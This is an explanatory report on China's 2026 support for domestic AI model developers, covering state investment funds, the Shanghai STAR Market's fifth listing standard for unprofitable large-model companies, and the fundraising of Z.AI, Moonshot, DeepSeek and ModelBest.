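# China's 2026 push to fund AI companies and ease their stock listings after Anthropic's Mythos

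## What did Beijing do for Chinese AI companies in 2026?

In 2026 China's central government put more state money into the country's AI companies and opened the Shanghai stock market to AI developers that had not yet made a profit. These companies build the large models behind chatbots and coding assistants. They compete with American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which have much more money and better access to advanced chips.

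The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2026 that Beijing was supporting domestic AI developers through a national fund and relaxing the rules on stock listings. The report, which the Greek newspaper To Vima also carried, linked the policy to Mythos, the American company Anthropic's most capable line of models, introduced that spring. Mythos can find security flaws in software, and according to the Journal it alarmed Chinese officials, who also knew that Washington can keep foreigners from using the top American models. The Journal also cited an industry association's estimate that nearly half of all equity investment in China (money exchanged for ownership of a company) went to AI in the first half of 2026. It did not specify whether the estimate includes stock-market sales as well as private deals.

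The Journal itself attributes both policies to Mythos, in two sentences of a long profile of two company founders, and cites no named official or document. Parts of both policies are older than Mythos. The Journal does not name the fund, but the most likely candidate is the National AI Industry Investment Fund, a 60 billion yuan (about $9 billion) fund for early-stage AI companies that dates from January 2025. The securities newspaper 证券时报 reports in *上交所发布发行上市审核规则适用指引第10号 人工智能大模型企业适用科创板第五套上市标准* that the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), which regulates the mainland stock markets, had already named AI in June 2025 as a field in which companies without profits should be able to list.

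### The institutions and the companies

Besides the CSRC, the main central bodies are the National Development and Reform Commission (the planning ministry), which helps decide which industries the state will build up, and the Ministry of Finance, which puts central money into national investment funds. Provincial and city governments run their own funds, and some of these governments were among the start-ups' first customers.

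Tang Jie, a Tsinghua University professor, spun the model developer Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, out of his laboratory in 2019. His former student Yang Zhilin leads Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, grew out of Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, and its powerful, inexpensive model briefly shook US stocks in January 2025. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, develops its own models and owns a stake in Moonshot. Unitree makes humanoid robots. MiniMax, a Shanghai model developer, went public in the same month as Z.AI.

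### Private rounds

A young AI company starts by selling new shares to a few chosen investors, typically venture capital firms, large technology groups and state funds. The price per share implies a value for the whole company. DeepSeek closed its first outside round in June 2026. The business newspaper 21世纪经济报道 reported in *科创板第五套标准拟扩容AI大模型 “梁文锋们”要来了* (2026) that the round raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) and valued the company at perhaps 400 billion yuan, including the new money. On those figures, the new shares made up about an eighth of DeepSeek. Liang personally invested 20 billion yuan, and the rest came from the internet group Tencent, the battery maker CATL and several others.

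The company gets cash that it normally never has to repay, and the investors get a stake that they cannot easily sell, plus whatever rights they negotiate. DeepSeek's commercial investors got no votes and accepted a five-year ban on selling, known as a lock-up, according to China Money Network's *The Rise of Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China’s AI IPO Rush* (2026). The National AI Industry Investment Fund got votes and had no lock-up.

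Early investors gain, at first only on paper, when later investors pay more. In May 2026, Caixin's *China's Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever* (2026) described how Moonshot had finished a funding round at a valuation of $8 billion and immediately opened another, eventually at $18 billion. Its valuation was above $30 billion by July, as ChinaTechNews reported in *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026), and $50 billion by September. Moonshot had no profit, so investors looked mainly at annual recurring revenue, which is current subscription and usage income expressed as a yearly rate. This reached $300 million in June, so a $30 billion valuation was 100 times annual recurring revenue.

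Private money in China is scarce by American standards. Venture investment, which covers only private rounds, totaled $20 billion in China and $267 billion in the United States in the first quarter of 2026, according to *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models* (Yap, 2026). Alvin Yap runs the Asian business of EquitiesFirst, a financing firm, and has an interest in telling founders to look for new sources of capital, but Caixin's reporting also suggests that private money is scarce. Chinese investment funds were seeking about two and a half times as much money as their backers had to offer, and most of the new capital came from state-backed investors. Some of it flows through government guidance funds, which the state seeds to draw other capital into sectors it has chosen. The state and the stock market are therefore the obvious next sources of money for a developer that needs billions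 of dollars for computing.

### A listing in Hong Kong or Shanghai

In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells new shares to the public and its stock begins to trade on an exchange. The company raises more cash and gets a market price for its shares, which it can use in later fundraising and in staff pay. In return, it has to publish its accounts. A listing is also the main way for early investors to sell their stakes, which they can do on the exchange once any lock-up period ends.

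Chinese companies have two main places to list, Hong Kong and the mainland. Hong Kong attracts global investors, though a mainland company still needs the CSRC's approval to list there. Shanghai and the other mainland exchanges trade yuan-priced A-shares and give access to domestic savings but little foreign money. China Money Network notes that companies in strategic sectors usually list on the mainland first. Many companies would like to list in both places. In *科创板第五套标准扩围至大模型企业，智谱、MiniMax“回A”有望提速*, investment bankers told 上海证券报 that mainland investors think more highly of good AI companies, and that the mainland market has long-term buyers such as the national social security fund.

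Before a company can list in Shanghai, an investment bank "tutors" it in the duties of a listed firm and reports on its progress to the regulator. After the regulator checks the result, the company applies to the exchange. The exchange examines the application, and the CSRC registers the offering before any shares go on sale.

For most AI developers, the obstacle to going public was the listing requirements. Z.AI had revenue of 724 million yuan in 2025 and lost 4.7 billion, according to the business site 财经网's *智谱科创板IPO辅导状态变更为“辅导验收”，拟募资150亿元* (2026). The fifth listing standard of the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies, requires neither profit nor substantial revenue if a company's expected market value is high enough and it meets certain technical conditions. On June 17, 2026, the CSRC's chairman, Wu Qing, announced that the regulator would extend this standard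 to developers of large AI models, according to Global Times' *China's top securities regulator to expand support for IPOs in AI field* (2026). The exchange published its guideline the same day.

Hong Kong had already allowed such companies to list. Z.AI listed there on January 8, 2026 at HK$116.20 a share and raised HK$4.3 billion, or about US$550 million.

### Selling more shares after the listing

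A listed company can raise more money through a share placement, a sale of new shares to selected investors, which takes far less time than an IPO. In July Z.AI set out to raise HK$31.4 billion this way, more than seven times the proceeds of its listing, as Cao reported in *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements* (2026). In September it announced plans to raise about $5 billion more through a placement and convertible bonds, which are loans that the lender may exchange for shares at a fixed price, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Gains as Chinese AI Giant Raises Revenue Forecast* (2026).

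None of this cash goes to the existing shareholders. They end up with a smaller fraction of a richer company, and whether that is a good trade depends on the share price at the time. Z.AI's shares peaked at HK$2,980 on June 26, stood at HK$740 in mid-September, and were down to HK$323.60 on November 20, according to 每日经济新闻's *智谱港股跌超10%* (2026). At that price, investors who had held since the listing still had nearly three times their money, while those who bought at the peak had lost 89 percent. Z.AI would have had to issue about nine times as many new shares in November as in late June to raise the same sum.

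Z.AI's monthly share filing of December 4, *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026), lists 20.14 billion yuan of convertible bonds due in 2027, with a conversion price of HK$892.50. No bondholder would want to convert at the November share price, so unless the shares almost triple, Z.AI will have to repay the debt in cash or refinance it.

### Central and local measures

The national fund and the CSRC's decision are central government measures. The Shanghai exchange's guideline is in effect one too, rather than a policy of Shanghai's city government, because the exchange wrote it under the CSRC's direction and it applies to companies from anywhere in China. *AI大模型企业适用科创板第五套上市标准* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster 央视新闻, says the exchange was also consulting on similar support for quantum technology, nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces, robotics and other fields.

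On July 23, 2026, Beijing's city government issued measures to speed up the use of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The measures cover model research, applications, new kinds of small business and open-source communities, and they require each district to pick one priority area for using agents. The city's AI industry raised more than 95 billion yuan (about $14 billion) in the first half of the year, over 30 percent of the national total, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026), which does not separate private rounds from stock-market sales.

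### Where things stood in late 2026

The Shanghai route was slow to raise money for the best-known developers. On June 1, Z.AI announced a plan to raise 15 billion yuan (about $2.2 billion) on the STAR Market, most of it for developing its models. In July the company denied press reports that it had withdrawn the preparatory filing, according to TechWeb's *智谱澄清：“已撤回A股发行”报道失实* (2026). The December filing shows that it still had no A-shares at the end of November, only Hong Kong shares and unlisted ones. MiniMax was still in pre-IPO tutoring in mid-October, according to 东方财富网's *MiniMax更新IPO辅导备案进展* (2026).

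Moonshot had to dismantle its overseas holding company before it filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing in early September, as Osawa reported in *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. It aimed to raise $3 billion, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot Files Confidential Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). A week later it was reportedly considering a second listing in Shanghai, partly because so many companies were waiting to list in Hong Kong, as Ruberry wrote in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (2026). By October the Hong Kong listing was expected in early 2027, according to Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* (2026). DeepSeek wants to list on the STAR Market, but not before the second quarter of 2027, and in October it went back to private investors for at least $12 billion, as Peng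 reported in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (2026).

The large sums that these developers raised in 2026 came from private and state investors and from Hong Kong, where the June change to the STAR Market rules does not apply. The companies still waiting to list also face a much worse market. The three main indexes of Chinese technology stocks lost about $1.7 trillion between the end of June and late November, according to Bloomberg data cited in *China's AI Bubble Has Burst* (Faisal, 2026).

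| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Beijing sets up the National AI Industry Investment Fund; DeepSeek's low-cost model shakes US stocks |
| June 2025 | The CSRC names AI as a field for the fifth listing standard |
| January 2026 | Z.AI and MiniMax list in Hong Kong |
| Spring 2026 | Anthropic introduces Mythos |
| June 2026 | Z.AI announces its STAR Market plan (June 1); DeepSeek confirms its first outside round (June 16); the CSRC and the Shanghai exchange open the fifth listing standard to large-model developers (June 17); Z.AI's shares peak (June 26) |
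| July 2026 | Z.AI seeks HK$31.4 billion in a placement; Moonshot releases its Kimi K3 model and prepares to list; the city of Beijing issues its AI agent measures (July 23) |
| August 2026 | Unitree and Alibaba sell shares; the Wall Street Journal links Beijing's support to Mythos |
| September 2026 | Moonshot files in Hong Kong; Z.AI announces a $5 billion fundraising |
| October 2026 | DeepSeek seeks at least $12 billion more from private investors |
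| November 2026 | Z.AI's shares fall to HK$323.60 (November 20) |
| December 2026 | Z.AI's filing shows no A-shares as of the end of November (December 4) |

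## How did the rules for listing AI companies in Shanghai change?

The STAR Market has accepted companies without profits since it opened in 2019. The reform of June 2026 gave developers of large AI models a workable way to list with little revenue and no profit, if investors value them highly enough and their technology has users.

### The five listing standards

To list on the STAR Market, a mainland company normally has to meet one of five standards. Each sets a minimum for the company's expected market value, which is the expected share price multiplied by the number of shares after the offering. The minimum is higher for standards with looser requirements for the company's accounts.

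| Standard | Minimum expected market value | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 billion yuan | Profits in both of the last two years, at least 50 million yuan in total; or a profit in the last year and revenue of at least 100 million yuan |
| Second | 1.5 billion yuan | Revenue of at least 200 million yuan in the last year; research spending of at least 15 percent of revenue over three years |
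| Third | 2 billion yuan | Revenue of at least 300 million yuan in the last year; at least 100 million yuan in cash from operations over three years |
| Fourth | 3 billion yuan | Revenue of at least 300 million yuan in the last year |
| Fifth | 4 billion yuan | No minimum profit or revenue; state approval of the main business or product, a large market and interim results |

Only the first standard requires a profit. By July 21, 2026, the board had admitted 63 unprofitable companies but only 24 companies under the fifth standard, according to 中国证券报 (2026). At least 39 unprofitable companies had therefore listed without using the fifth standard.

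Even before the reform, a model developer with 200 million yuan (about $30 million) in revenue could try to list under the second standard, since such companies spend far more than 15 percent of their revenue on research. Z.AI had more than three times that revenue in 2025, and it announced its Shanghai plan two weeks before the rules changed. The reform matters most to developers that have spent heavily on their models but have little revenue.

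The fifth standard was the only one open to these companies, and it suited drug makers much better. A drug company can spend years on trials before it sells anything, and the listing rules specify the interim result it needs, which is permission to start mid-stage (phase II) trials of at least one core product. Companies in other industries had no comparable milestone. They had to show a clear technical advantage, and a model developer and its bank could only guess what the exchange would accept as proof.

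AI was already an eligible sector under the application rules that the Shanghai Stock Exchange revised in April 2024. The CSRC separately tests whether an applicant is really a technology company, based on its research spending, research staff, patents and revenue. A 2024 draft revision of that test, *关于修改《科创属性评价指引（试行）》的决定（征求意见稿）*, exempted applicants under the fifth standard from the revenue requirement.

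However, a company that met every written condition could still wait a long time for approval. By July 2023, four years after trading began, 20 companies had listed on the board under the fifth standard, as 黄 reported in *四年昂首阔步 科创板打造资本市场高质量发展引擎* (2023). The CSRC began to slow the pace of new listings in August 2023, and only four more companies listed under the standard in the next three years.

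### From the 2025 reform to the June 2026 guideline

In June 2025 the CSRC published opinions on reforming the STAR Market. The reforms created a "growth tier" for unprofitable companies and extended the fifth standard to AI, commercial spaceflight and the low-altitude economy (drones and other low-flying aircraft). The exchange still had to decide what companies in each field should prove, and did so for rocket makers before AI.

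Wu Qing announced the extension to large-model developers, among other reforms, at the Lujiazui Forum, an annual finance conference in Shanghai. The reforms also included speeding up the introduction of shelf offerings, according to 昝 (2026), in *深化资本市场改革 以制度包容赋能新质生产力发展*. In a shelf offering, a company gets approval once and then sells its securities in several batches, which suits a business that repeatedly needs to raise money for computing.

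The exchange justified the change in *SSE Issues Review Guidelines on the Application of the Fifth Set* (2026) by arguing that model developers need to keep spending on research, computing power and specialist staff, and that the Chinese ones were already selling their products on a large scale. Peng Zhaohui, an investment banker at Ping An Securities, told 昝 that these companies become profitable late, so profit thresholds suit them poorly. Li Qiusuo, a strategist at the investment bank CICC, added that China is among the leaders in AI but has few listed AI companies. Both work for firms that earn fees from share sales. Still, Z.AI's 2025 loss was more than six times its revenue, which supports Peng's point about late profits.

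### What a model developer has to prove

The exchange's Guideline No. 10 has 15 articles and took effect the day it was released. It applies to companies whose main business is developing their own large models, or providing model services or applications. Both general-purpose and industry-specific models qualify.

The central condition concerns the product. When a company applies, it must have launched at least one large model that has achieved "large-scale application." The guideline does not put a number on this. The applicant has to make its case with evidence such as:

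- how many users it has, or how many devices run its model;
- how much customers have recently used the model;
- where the model ranks in downloads on the main AI platforms;
- how businesses use it in practice.

Download rankings favor developers of open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. A developer can rank highly without earning anything from the downloads.

The company must also show that its technology is ahead of its competitors'. To judge this, the exchange looks at the model's size, abilities, robustness and safety, at progress on AI agents and on models that handle more than text, and at rankings in the main Chinese and foreign evaluations over the past year. A leading role in a national AI project can also count. A company that makes models for one industry must also show expert knowledge and reliable performance in that industry.

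Rocket makers face a much clearer test than AI companies, because anyone can check whether a rocket reached orbit, while the exchange must judge whether a model has enough users. Under the Shanghai Stock Exchange's Guideline No. 9, rocket makers must have put a payload into orbit with a medium or large rocket that uses reusable technology. Of five rocket makers preparing to list, only LandSpace had flown such a rocket when the rules came out, according to Jiemian News' *China refines STAR Market IPO rules for pre-profit rocket firms*.

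The developer also needs a prominent position in its industry, a clear market and a definite plan for making money from its models. It must have obtained the government approvals and completed the filings that Chinese law requires for public AI services. If it operates abroad, it must follow the rules on exporting technology and moving data across borders. According to the exchange's drafting notes, investment by experienced professional investors is an important factor in judging a company's standing.

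*Shanghai's STAR Market welcomes AI model company IPOs* (2026), by the consultancy Trivium China, calls the fifth standard the board's most permissive tier. That is true of its financial requirements, but a company that relies on it has to persuade the exchange that it is one of the leaders in its field, while a company with 300 million yuan in revenue can point to that figure. The reform therefore does little for a small developer that has neither revenue nor a reputation.

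### ModelBest's path to a listing

ModelBest, a Beijing developer that grew out of a Tsinghua University laboratory, may be the first to test the new guideline. It makes small models that run on phones, in cars and on robots. It raised more than 5 billion yuan (about $740 million) in private funding in the first half of 2026, at a valuation of over 20 billion yuan, according to 中国基金报's *知名AI独角兽面壁智能，启动IPO* (2026). That valuation is five times the minimum market value under the fifth standard.

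On August 5 ModelBest became a joint-stock company, as 李 reported in *200亿估值清华系独角兽加入AI上市潮 面壁智能启动IPO* (2026). It needed this legal form to offer shares to the public. On August 11 it registered for pre-listing tutoring with the CSRC's Beijing office and named CITIC Securities as its tutor, according to 第一财经's *面壁智能启动IPO* (2026). The old rules would have allowed both steps, because a company does not have to meet a listing standard to begin tutoring.

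#### An optional private review

A company can ask the Shanghai Stock Exchange for a confidential pre-review before it applies to list. The exchange proposed this in June 2025 for companies that could suffer serious harm if they revealed their technology or listing plans too early. The company's bank submits nearly the same documents as for a real application and explains why the company needs secrecy. The exchange then asks the company questions and gives its opinion.

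The documents and the outcome stay confidential, so a company can discover a fatal problem without its competitors and customers finding out. The Shanghai Stock Exchange stressed in its notes on the draft that a favorable opinion is not a promise of approval, and the company still has to apply in the normal way. In April 2026 the Shenzhen Stock Exchange set up a similar procedure for ChiNext, its board for growth companies.

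#### Application, review and sale

The old rules would have stopped a developer with no profit and less than 200 million yuan in revenue at the formal application, when an applicant has to choose a listing standard. Such a company fails the first four standards, and before June 2026 it had no reliable way to show that it met the fifth. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's draft general review rules require the exchange to end its review if a company does not meet the listing conditions.

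ModelBest's revenue, which it will have to disclose in its prospectus, will determine whether it needs the fifth standard. It has plenty of evidence to answer the exchange's other questions. Users have downloaded its MiniCPM models more than 43 million times, and they already run in cars and phones. In July China's internet regulator published its first list of AI models registered for use on phones. ModelBest was the only large-model company among the seven suppliers to take part with its own on-device model, according to 中国基金报.

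After the exchange approves the listing and the CSRC registers it, the company and its bank ask institutional investors what they would pay, set a price and sell the shares. An unprofitable company goes into the growth tier once trading starts.

A person close to ModelBest said in August that the company hoped to list by the end of the year, according to 财新网's *端侧模型企业面壁智能启动IPO辅导 最新估值超200亿元* (2026). That was ambitious because tutoring normally lasts at least three months. ModelBest could hardly have applied before mid-November, leaving about seven weeks for the review, registration and share sale.

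### The city of Shanghai's July plan

On July 23 the city of Shanghai released a plan to help technology companies raise money. Nurmamat (2026) reported that the plan would let AI and nuclear fusion companies go public before they make a profit. The exchange and the CSRC decide the listing standards, so the city cannot do this alone, but the CSRC's Shanghai office was one of the nine bodies that issued the plan.

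The plan, *上海市充分发挥直接融资功能 进一步加强科技金融服务的若干措施* (2026), is dated June 30. It calls for guidelines that would let AI and low-altitude companies use the fifth standard. The exchange had already issued the guideline for large models on June 17, so this part of the plan gave model developers nothing new. The plan also urges companies and officials to make good use of the pre-review procedure.

The plan's measure on later share sales could matter more, because model developers need to raise money repeatedly, as Z.AI did through its share sales in Hong Kong. The measure would allow companies that listed without profits to raise more money while still unprofitable, even if their shares have fallen below the offer price. It also supports shelf offerings and a review of how long companies must wait between share sales. If the exchange and the CSRC carry it out, a developer could list in Shanghai with a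 fairly small offering and raise most of its money afterward.

### Who has listed under the fifth standard

By early December 2026, no large-model developer was reported to have listed in Shanghai under the fifth standard. The plans of Z.AI, MiniMax, DeepSeek and ModelBest were still pending. Unitree did list in Shanghai, but it makes robots, and the exchange's listing committee had already approved its offering when Wu announced the change for model developers.

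Most companies that have used the fifth standard are in medicine. Liu Yi, an analyst at CITIC Securities, said in June that biomedicine was the first industry to prove that the 2025 reform worked, according to 环球网's *科创板开板七年,硬科技矩阵引领产业跃迁* (2026). Commercial spaceflight had not yet had its first cases.

### The risk to small investors

When a loss-making company lists, its early backers can eventually sell their shares to people who know far less about it. The new owners have no earnings to judge the price by, and they bear the loss if profits never come. The collapse of Z.AI's shares in Hong Kong shows how much they can lose. The fifth standard also depends on expected market value, so more companies qualify during a boom, when their shares are most likely to be overpriced.

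The main protection is a limit on who may buy. An individual needs at least 500,000 yuan (about $74,000) in a brokerage account and two years of trading experience to trade STAR Market shares directly. The consultancy PwC explained in *科创板开启中国资本市场的新时代* (2023) that this requirement is meant to increase the share of institutional investors. People with less money can still buy STAR Market shares through funds, and the city of Shanghai's plan encourages asset managers to offer more technology funds. A fund spreads the risk over many companies, but its customers have less reason to study any one of them.

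The growth tier is meant to make the risk visible. It began in July 2025 with the 32 listed companies that had not yet made a profit, according to Global Times' *SSE releases guidelines on setting up of a sci-tech growth tier* (2025). Those companies can leave after their first profitable year. Companies that join later must meet the tougher conditions of the first listing standard to leave, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's notes on the final rules, so a single small profit is not enough for a new AI company.

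While a company is unprofitable, its controlling shareholders, directors, senior managers and key technical staff may not sell their pre-listing shares for three full financial years after it lists. Venture funds can usually sell after one year.

Guideline No. 10 requires AI companies to warn investors that their research may fail or their products may sell badly. The banks must check each company's claims about its technology and users, and give a clear opinion on them. This gives investors better information, although the company pays the bank that checks its claims.

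The exchange's preference for companies with experienced backers has a similar weakness. Those backers may have studied the company closely, but they usually bought in at a much lower price. ModelBest's shareholders, which include Huawei's investment arm Hubble, China Telecom and Z.AI, could make money at an offer price that turns out to be far too high for IPO investors.

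## Where does the state's money come from, and how does it reach companies?

Most of the new money that Chinese venture funds raise now comes from the state, which passes it to companies through several layers of funds. State-owned capital made up 82 percent of new commitments to these funds in 2024, according to Leia Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* (August 2026). DeepSeek is an exception. State investors supplied less than a fifth of the about 156.5 billion yuan (about $23 billion) it raised in two private rounds in 2026.

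### How the state became the main investor

Foreign firms such as IDG and Goldman Sachs financed the first generation of Chinese internet companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. Deals with at least one foreign investor made up 54.8 percent of the value of Chinese venture deals in 2018, but only about 20 percent in 2023. Funds that raise money in dollars fell from nearly 14 percent of China's venture fundraising in 2021 to barely 1 percent by early 2025. Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace who interviewed investors in China, attributes the retreat to tensions between China and the United States, which American limits on investment in Chinese AI made worse.

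Private Chinese investors could not fill the gap. Much of their money had come from savings products that banks and other financial firms sold to the public, and new rules restricted these products in 2018. In 2021 the government cracked down on the internet industry. It fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for anticompetitive behavior and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi, which eventually had to leave the New York Stock Exchange. A dispute over audits also led the US government to threaten other Chinese companies with delisting. Because venture investors depend on listings to sell their stakes, these events made start-ups less attractive to them.

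By 2024 venture fundraising was at its lowest level in almost a decade. Total investment in private Chinese companies, excluding stock-market sales, fell for the fourth year in a row, to 638.1 billion yuan, according to Tsinghua University figures in China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025). The state's share therefore rose partly because other investors left, so the 82 percent figure alone does not show how much more the state was spending.

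The state's share seems to have kept growing. State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 percent of the capital committed in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79 percent in 2021, as Chen reported in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (2026). These figures, from the data provider Zerone, cover a different market from Wang's, so they do not show that the state's share rose from 82 to 90 percent in a year.

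Private investors also doubt that Chinese AI will be profitable, Lee argues in *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* (2026). The big American cloud companies can sell computing and AI services worldwide, while their Chinese counterparts earn 90 to 95 percent of their revenue at home, where developers are in a price war. Lee adds that state money can fund data centers and research but cannot make customers pay for the results.

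### The main state funds

The most common vehicle is the government guidance fund, for which central, provincial and city governments provide the initial money. These funds are supposed to build up strategic industries and make China less dependent on foreign suppliers. Before AI, they helped finance electric vehicles, renewable energy and 5G networks.

By the end of 2024, China had 2,178 guidance funds with 7.7 trillion yuan (about $1.1 trillion) in committed capital, according to figures Wang cites from the research firm Zero2IPO. Backers have promised this money, but a fund normally collects it in installments as it finds companies to invest in, so the amount paid in can be much smaller. Wang does not give that amount.

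The 7.7 trillion yuan also includes funds for public infrastructure. The other 2,023 funds had 6.44 trillion yuan in commitments, or 62 percent of their combined target of 10.39 trillion. These totals cover about two decades and many industries. AI-related firms received nearly a quarter of guidance-fund capital between 2000 and 2023.

The central government also has several large national funds:

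| Fund | Start | Size | Remit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Fund, phase one | 2014 | 138.7 billion yuan | Chip factories, memory, equipment and materials |
| Big Fund, phase two | 2019 | 204 billion yuan | Chip industry |
| Big Fund, phase three | 2024 | 344 billion yuan | More AI chips and chipmaking equipment |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | January 2025 | 60 billion yuan | Early-stage AI companies, from computing and data to robots and self-driving cars |
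| National venture capital guidance fund | 2025 | 100 billion yuan | Chips, quantum technology, biopharmaceuticals, AI and other priority industries |

The Ministry of Finance and the state-owned China Development Bank provided most of the money for the Big Fund, formally the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund. Its three phases total 686.7 billion yuan. The third is about as large as the $52.7 billion that the American CHIPS and Science Act set aside for semiconductors, but the American program gives grants and tax credits, while the Big Fund buys shares. Its investments include SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, and the memory maker YMTC. AI developers get none of this money directly, but they benefit if it leads to better Chinese chips.

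The Ministry of Finance and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology set up the 60 billion yuan National AI Industry Investment Fund, which a state-backed firm in Shanghai manages. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, wrote in The Wire China in 2026 that the fund's initial capital came from the Big Fund's third phase. Wang says only part of it did. Either way, adding the 60 billion yuan to the Big Fund's 344 billion counts some money twice.

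The Ministry of Finance and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning ministry, created the 100 billion yuan venture fund. It has three regional funds: one for Beijing and its surroundings, one for the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, and one for the Greater Bay Area around Hong Kong. By August 2026 they had signed more than 25 deals.

These funds are only part of the state's support for technology. China Banking News puts science and technology spending in the 2025 budget at 1.24 trillion yuan. Banks, most of which the state controls, had lent 3.27 trillion yuan to small and medium-sized technology companies by the end of 2024. Both figures cover far more than AI. A developer without profits would struggle to repay a bank loan, so selling shares to investors suits it better.

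### From the Ministry of Finance to a start-up

Suppose the Ministry of Finance puts one yuan into the national venture fund. National fund managers rarely choose start-ups themselves, so they pass the yuan to a regional fund, such as the one for the Yangtze River Delta. The regional fund invests it in a smaller sub-fund, which a private venture capital firm typically runs. That firm adds money from other investors, looks for a promising company and negotiates a price. The yuan reaches the company when the sub-fund buys new shares in it. If the company later lists or finds a buyer, the sub-fund can sell its shares and pass the proceeds back up the chain.

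The state gives up some control to venture firms in exchange for their expertise and their ability to bring in other investors. Some state backers still insist on approving every investment, and some veto or pick companies. Local governments often require companies to put some of the money back into the local economy.

A successful company can receive money from many governments. Unitree, which is based in Hangzhou, took investment from Shenzhen Capital Group and the state-backed China Internet Investment Fund. Later it added the Beijing Robotics Industry Investment Fund and the Shanghai Science and Technology Innovation Fund, as well as Tencent, Alibaba and other private companies.

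#### Can 100 billion yuan attract a trillion?

Officials want the venture fund's 100 billion yuan of central government money to draw in nearly a trillion yuan from local governments and private investors over the fund's lifetime.

The regional funds have provided little of this so far. Each has registered capital of 30 to 47 billion yuan, and the three together have 107 to 124 billion. If the national fund supplied its full 100 billion, other backers added only 7 to 24 billion to the regional funds. Nearly all of the rest would have to come from investors in the sub-funds and in the companies themselves.

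The target is still arithmetically possible. Suppose other investors add 0.15 yuan to one yuan of central government money, giving a regional fund 1.15 yuan, and the regional fund provides a third of a sub-fund's money. The sub-fund then has 3.45 yuan. If it provides a third of a company's funding round, the company raises 10.35 yuan, including 9.35 yuan from other investors.

But many of those other investors are also part of the state. If the trillion yuan came from the same mix of backers as new venture commitments in 2024, 820 billion would be state money and 180 billion private. Each yuan from the central government would then attract less than two yuan of private money. Some of this private money would probably have gone to the same companies anyway, especially those with more willing investors than they need.

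### Who paid for DeepSeek

A state fund invested in DeepSeek even though the company had plenty of willing investors. In July 2026, DeepSeek's operating company registered the National AI Industry Investment Fund as a shareholder with 0.28 percent, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). The other outside investors in the first round hold their shares through a partnership, which received 8.52 percent.

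The fund paid about 980 million yuan (about $145 million) for its stake in DeepSeek, as 郭 reported in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (2026). That price valued DeepSeek at about 350 billion yuan, within the range of about 330 to 400 billion in press reports from June. 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026) derived a similar valuation of 320 to 350 billion yuan from the disclosures of two listed companies with tiny indirect stakes.

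Zhang argues that the government wants investments like this one to coordinate DeepSeek's products with the rest of the Chinese AI industry, especially with domestic chips. DeepSeek has reportedly adapted its V4 models to Huawei's Ascend chips, which fits this argument. Unlike the partnership's investors, the fund has votes, but its 0.28 percent stake is too small to force DeepSeek to do anything. If the government does influence DeepSeek's choice of chips, it must rely mainly on other pressure or support.

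#### The second round

According to 刘's *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (2026), which draws on earlier media reports, DeepSeek began its second funding round in mid-July with a target of 50 billion yuan and raised the target twice. It finished with about 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.8 billion), well above the $12 billion minimum in press reports from early October. The article puts the new valuation at about 615.5 billion yuan, including the new money. As of November 20, DeepSeek had not disclosed how much it raised, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026).

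The official registration records do not give the amount either, but they closely match the press reports. In November, 31 new investors joined a second partnership, which owns 17.265 percent of DeepSeek. Tencent reportedly paid 10 billion yuan and holds 9.5653 percent of the partnership, which implies that the partnership paid about 104.5 billion yuan.

The missing billion probably came from the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which is not a member of the partnership. The fund invested another 1 billion yuan, according to the technology site 智东西's summary of The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. The registration records support this. DeepSeek's registered capital grew by slightly more than the partnership's stake can explain, and the difference is worth about 1 billion yuan at the new valuation.

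The Information also reported that state investors supplied 27 percent of the second round, up from 2 percent of the first. The list of investors in 杨's *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026) makes it possible to check the higher figure. If every member of the partnership paid the same price as Tencent, the state-backed investors contributed these amounts:

| Investor | Share of the partnership | Approximate payment |
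|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 7.65 percent | 8 billion yuan |
| CITIC Securities | 7.65 percent | 8 billion yuan |
| Fund linked to the insurer China Life | 4.78 percent | 5 billion yuan |
| China Telecom | 2.87 percent | 3 billion yuan |
| Two funds linked to the investment bank CICC | 1.91 percent | 2 billion yuan |
| Fund linked to the chipmaker SMIC | 1.60 percent | 1.7 billion yuan |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | Invested separately | 1 billion yuan |

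Together they paid about 28.7 billion yuan, or 27 percent of the round. Most of it came from state-controlled telecom and financial companies. The National AI Industry Investment Fund contributed only about 2 billion yuan over both rounds, or 1.3 percent of the total, so its absence would have made little financial difference to DeepSeek.

The percentages probably leave out some indirect state money. The national fund's 980 million yuan makes up the entire 2 percent in the first round, but 证券时报 found that several large state banks also held indirect stakes through the National Green Development Fund.

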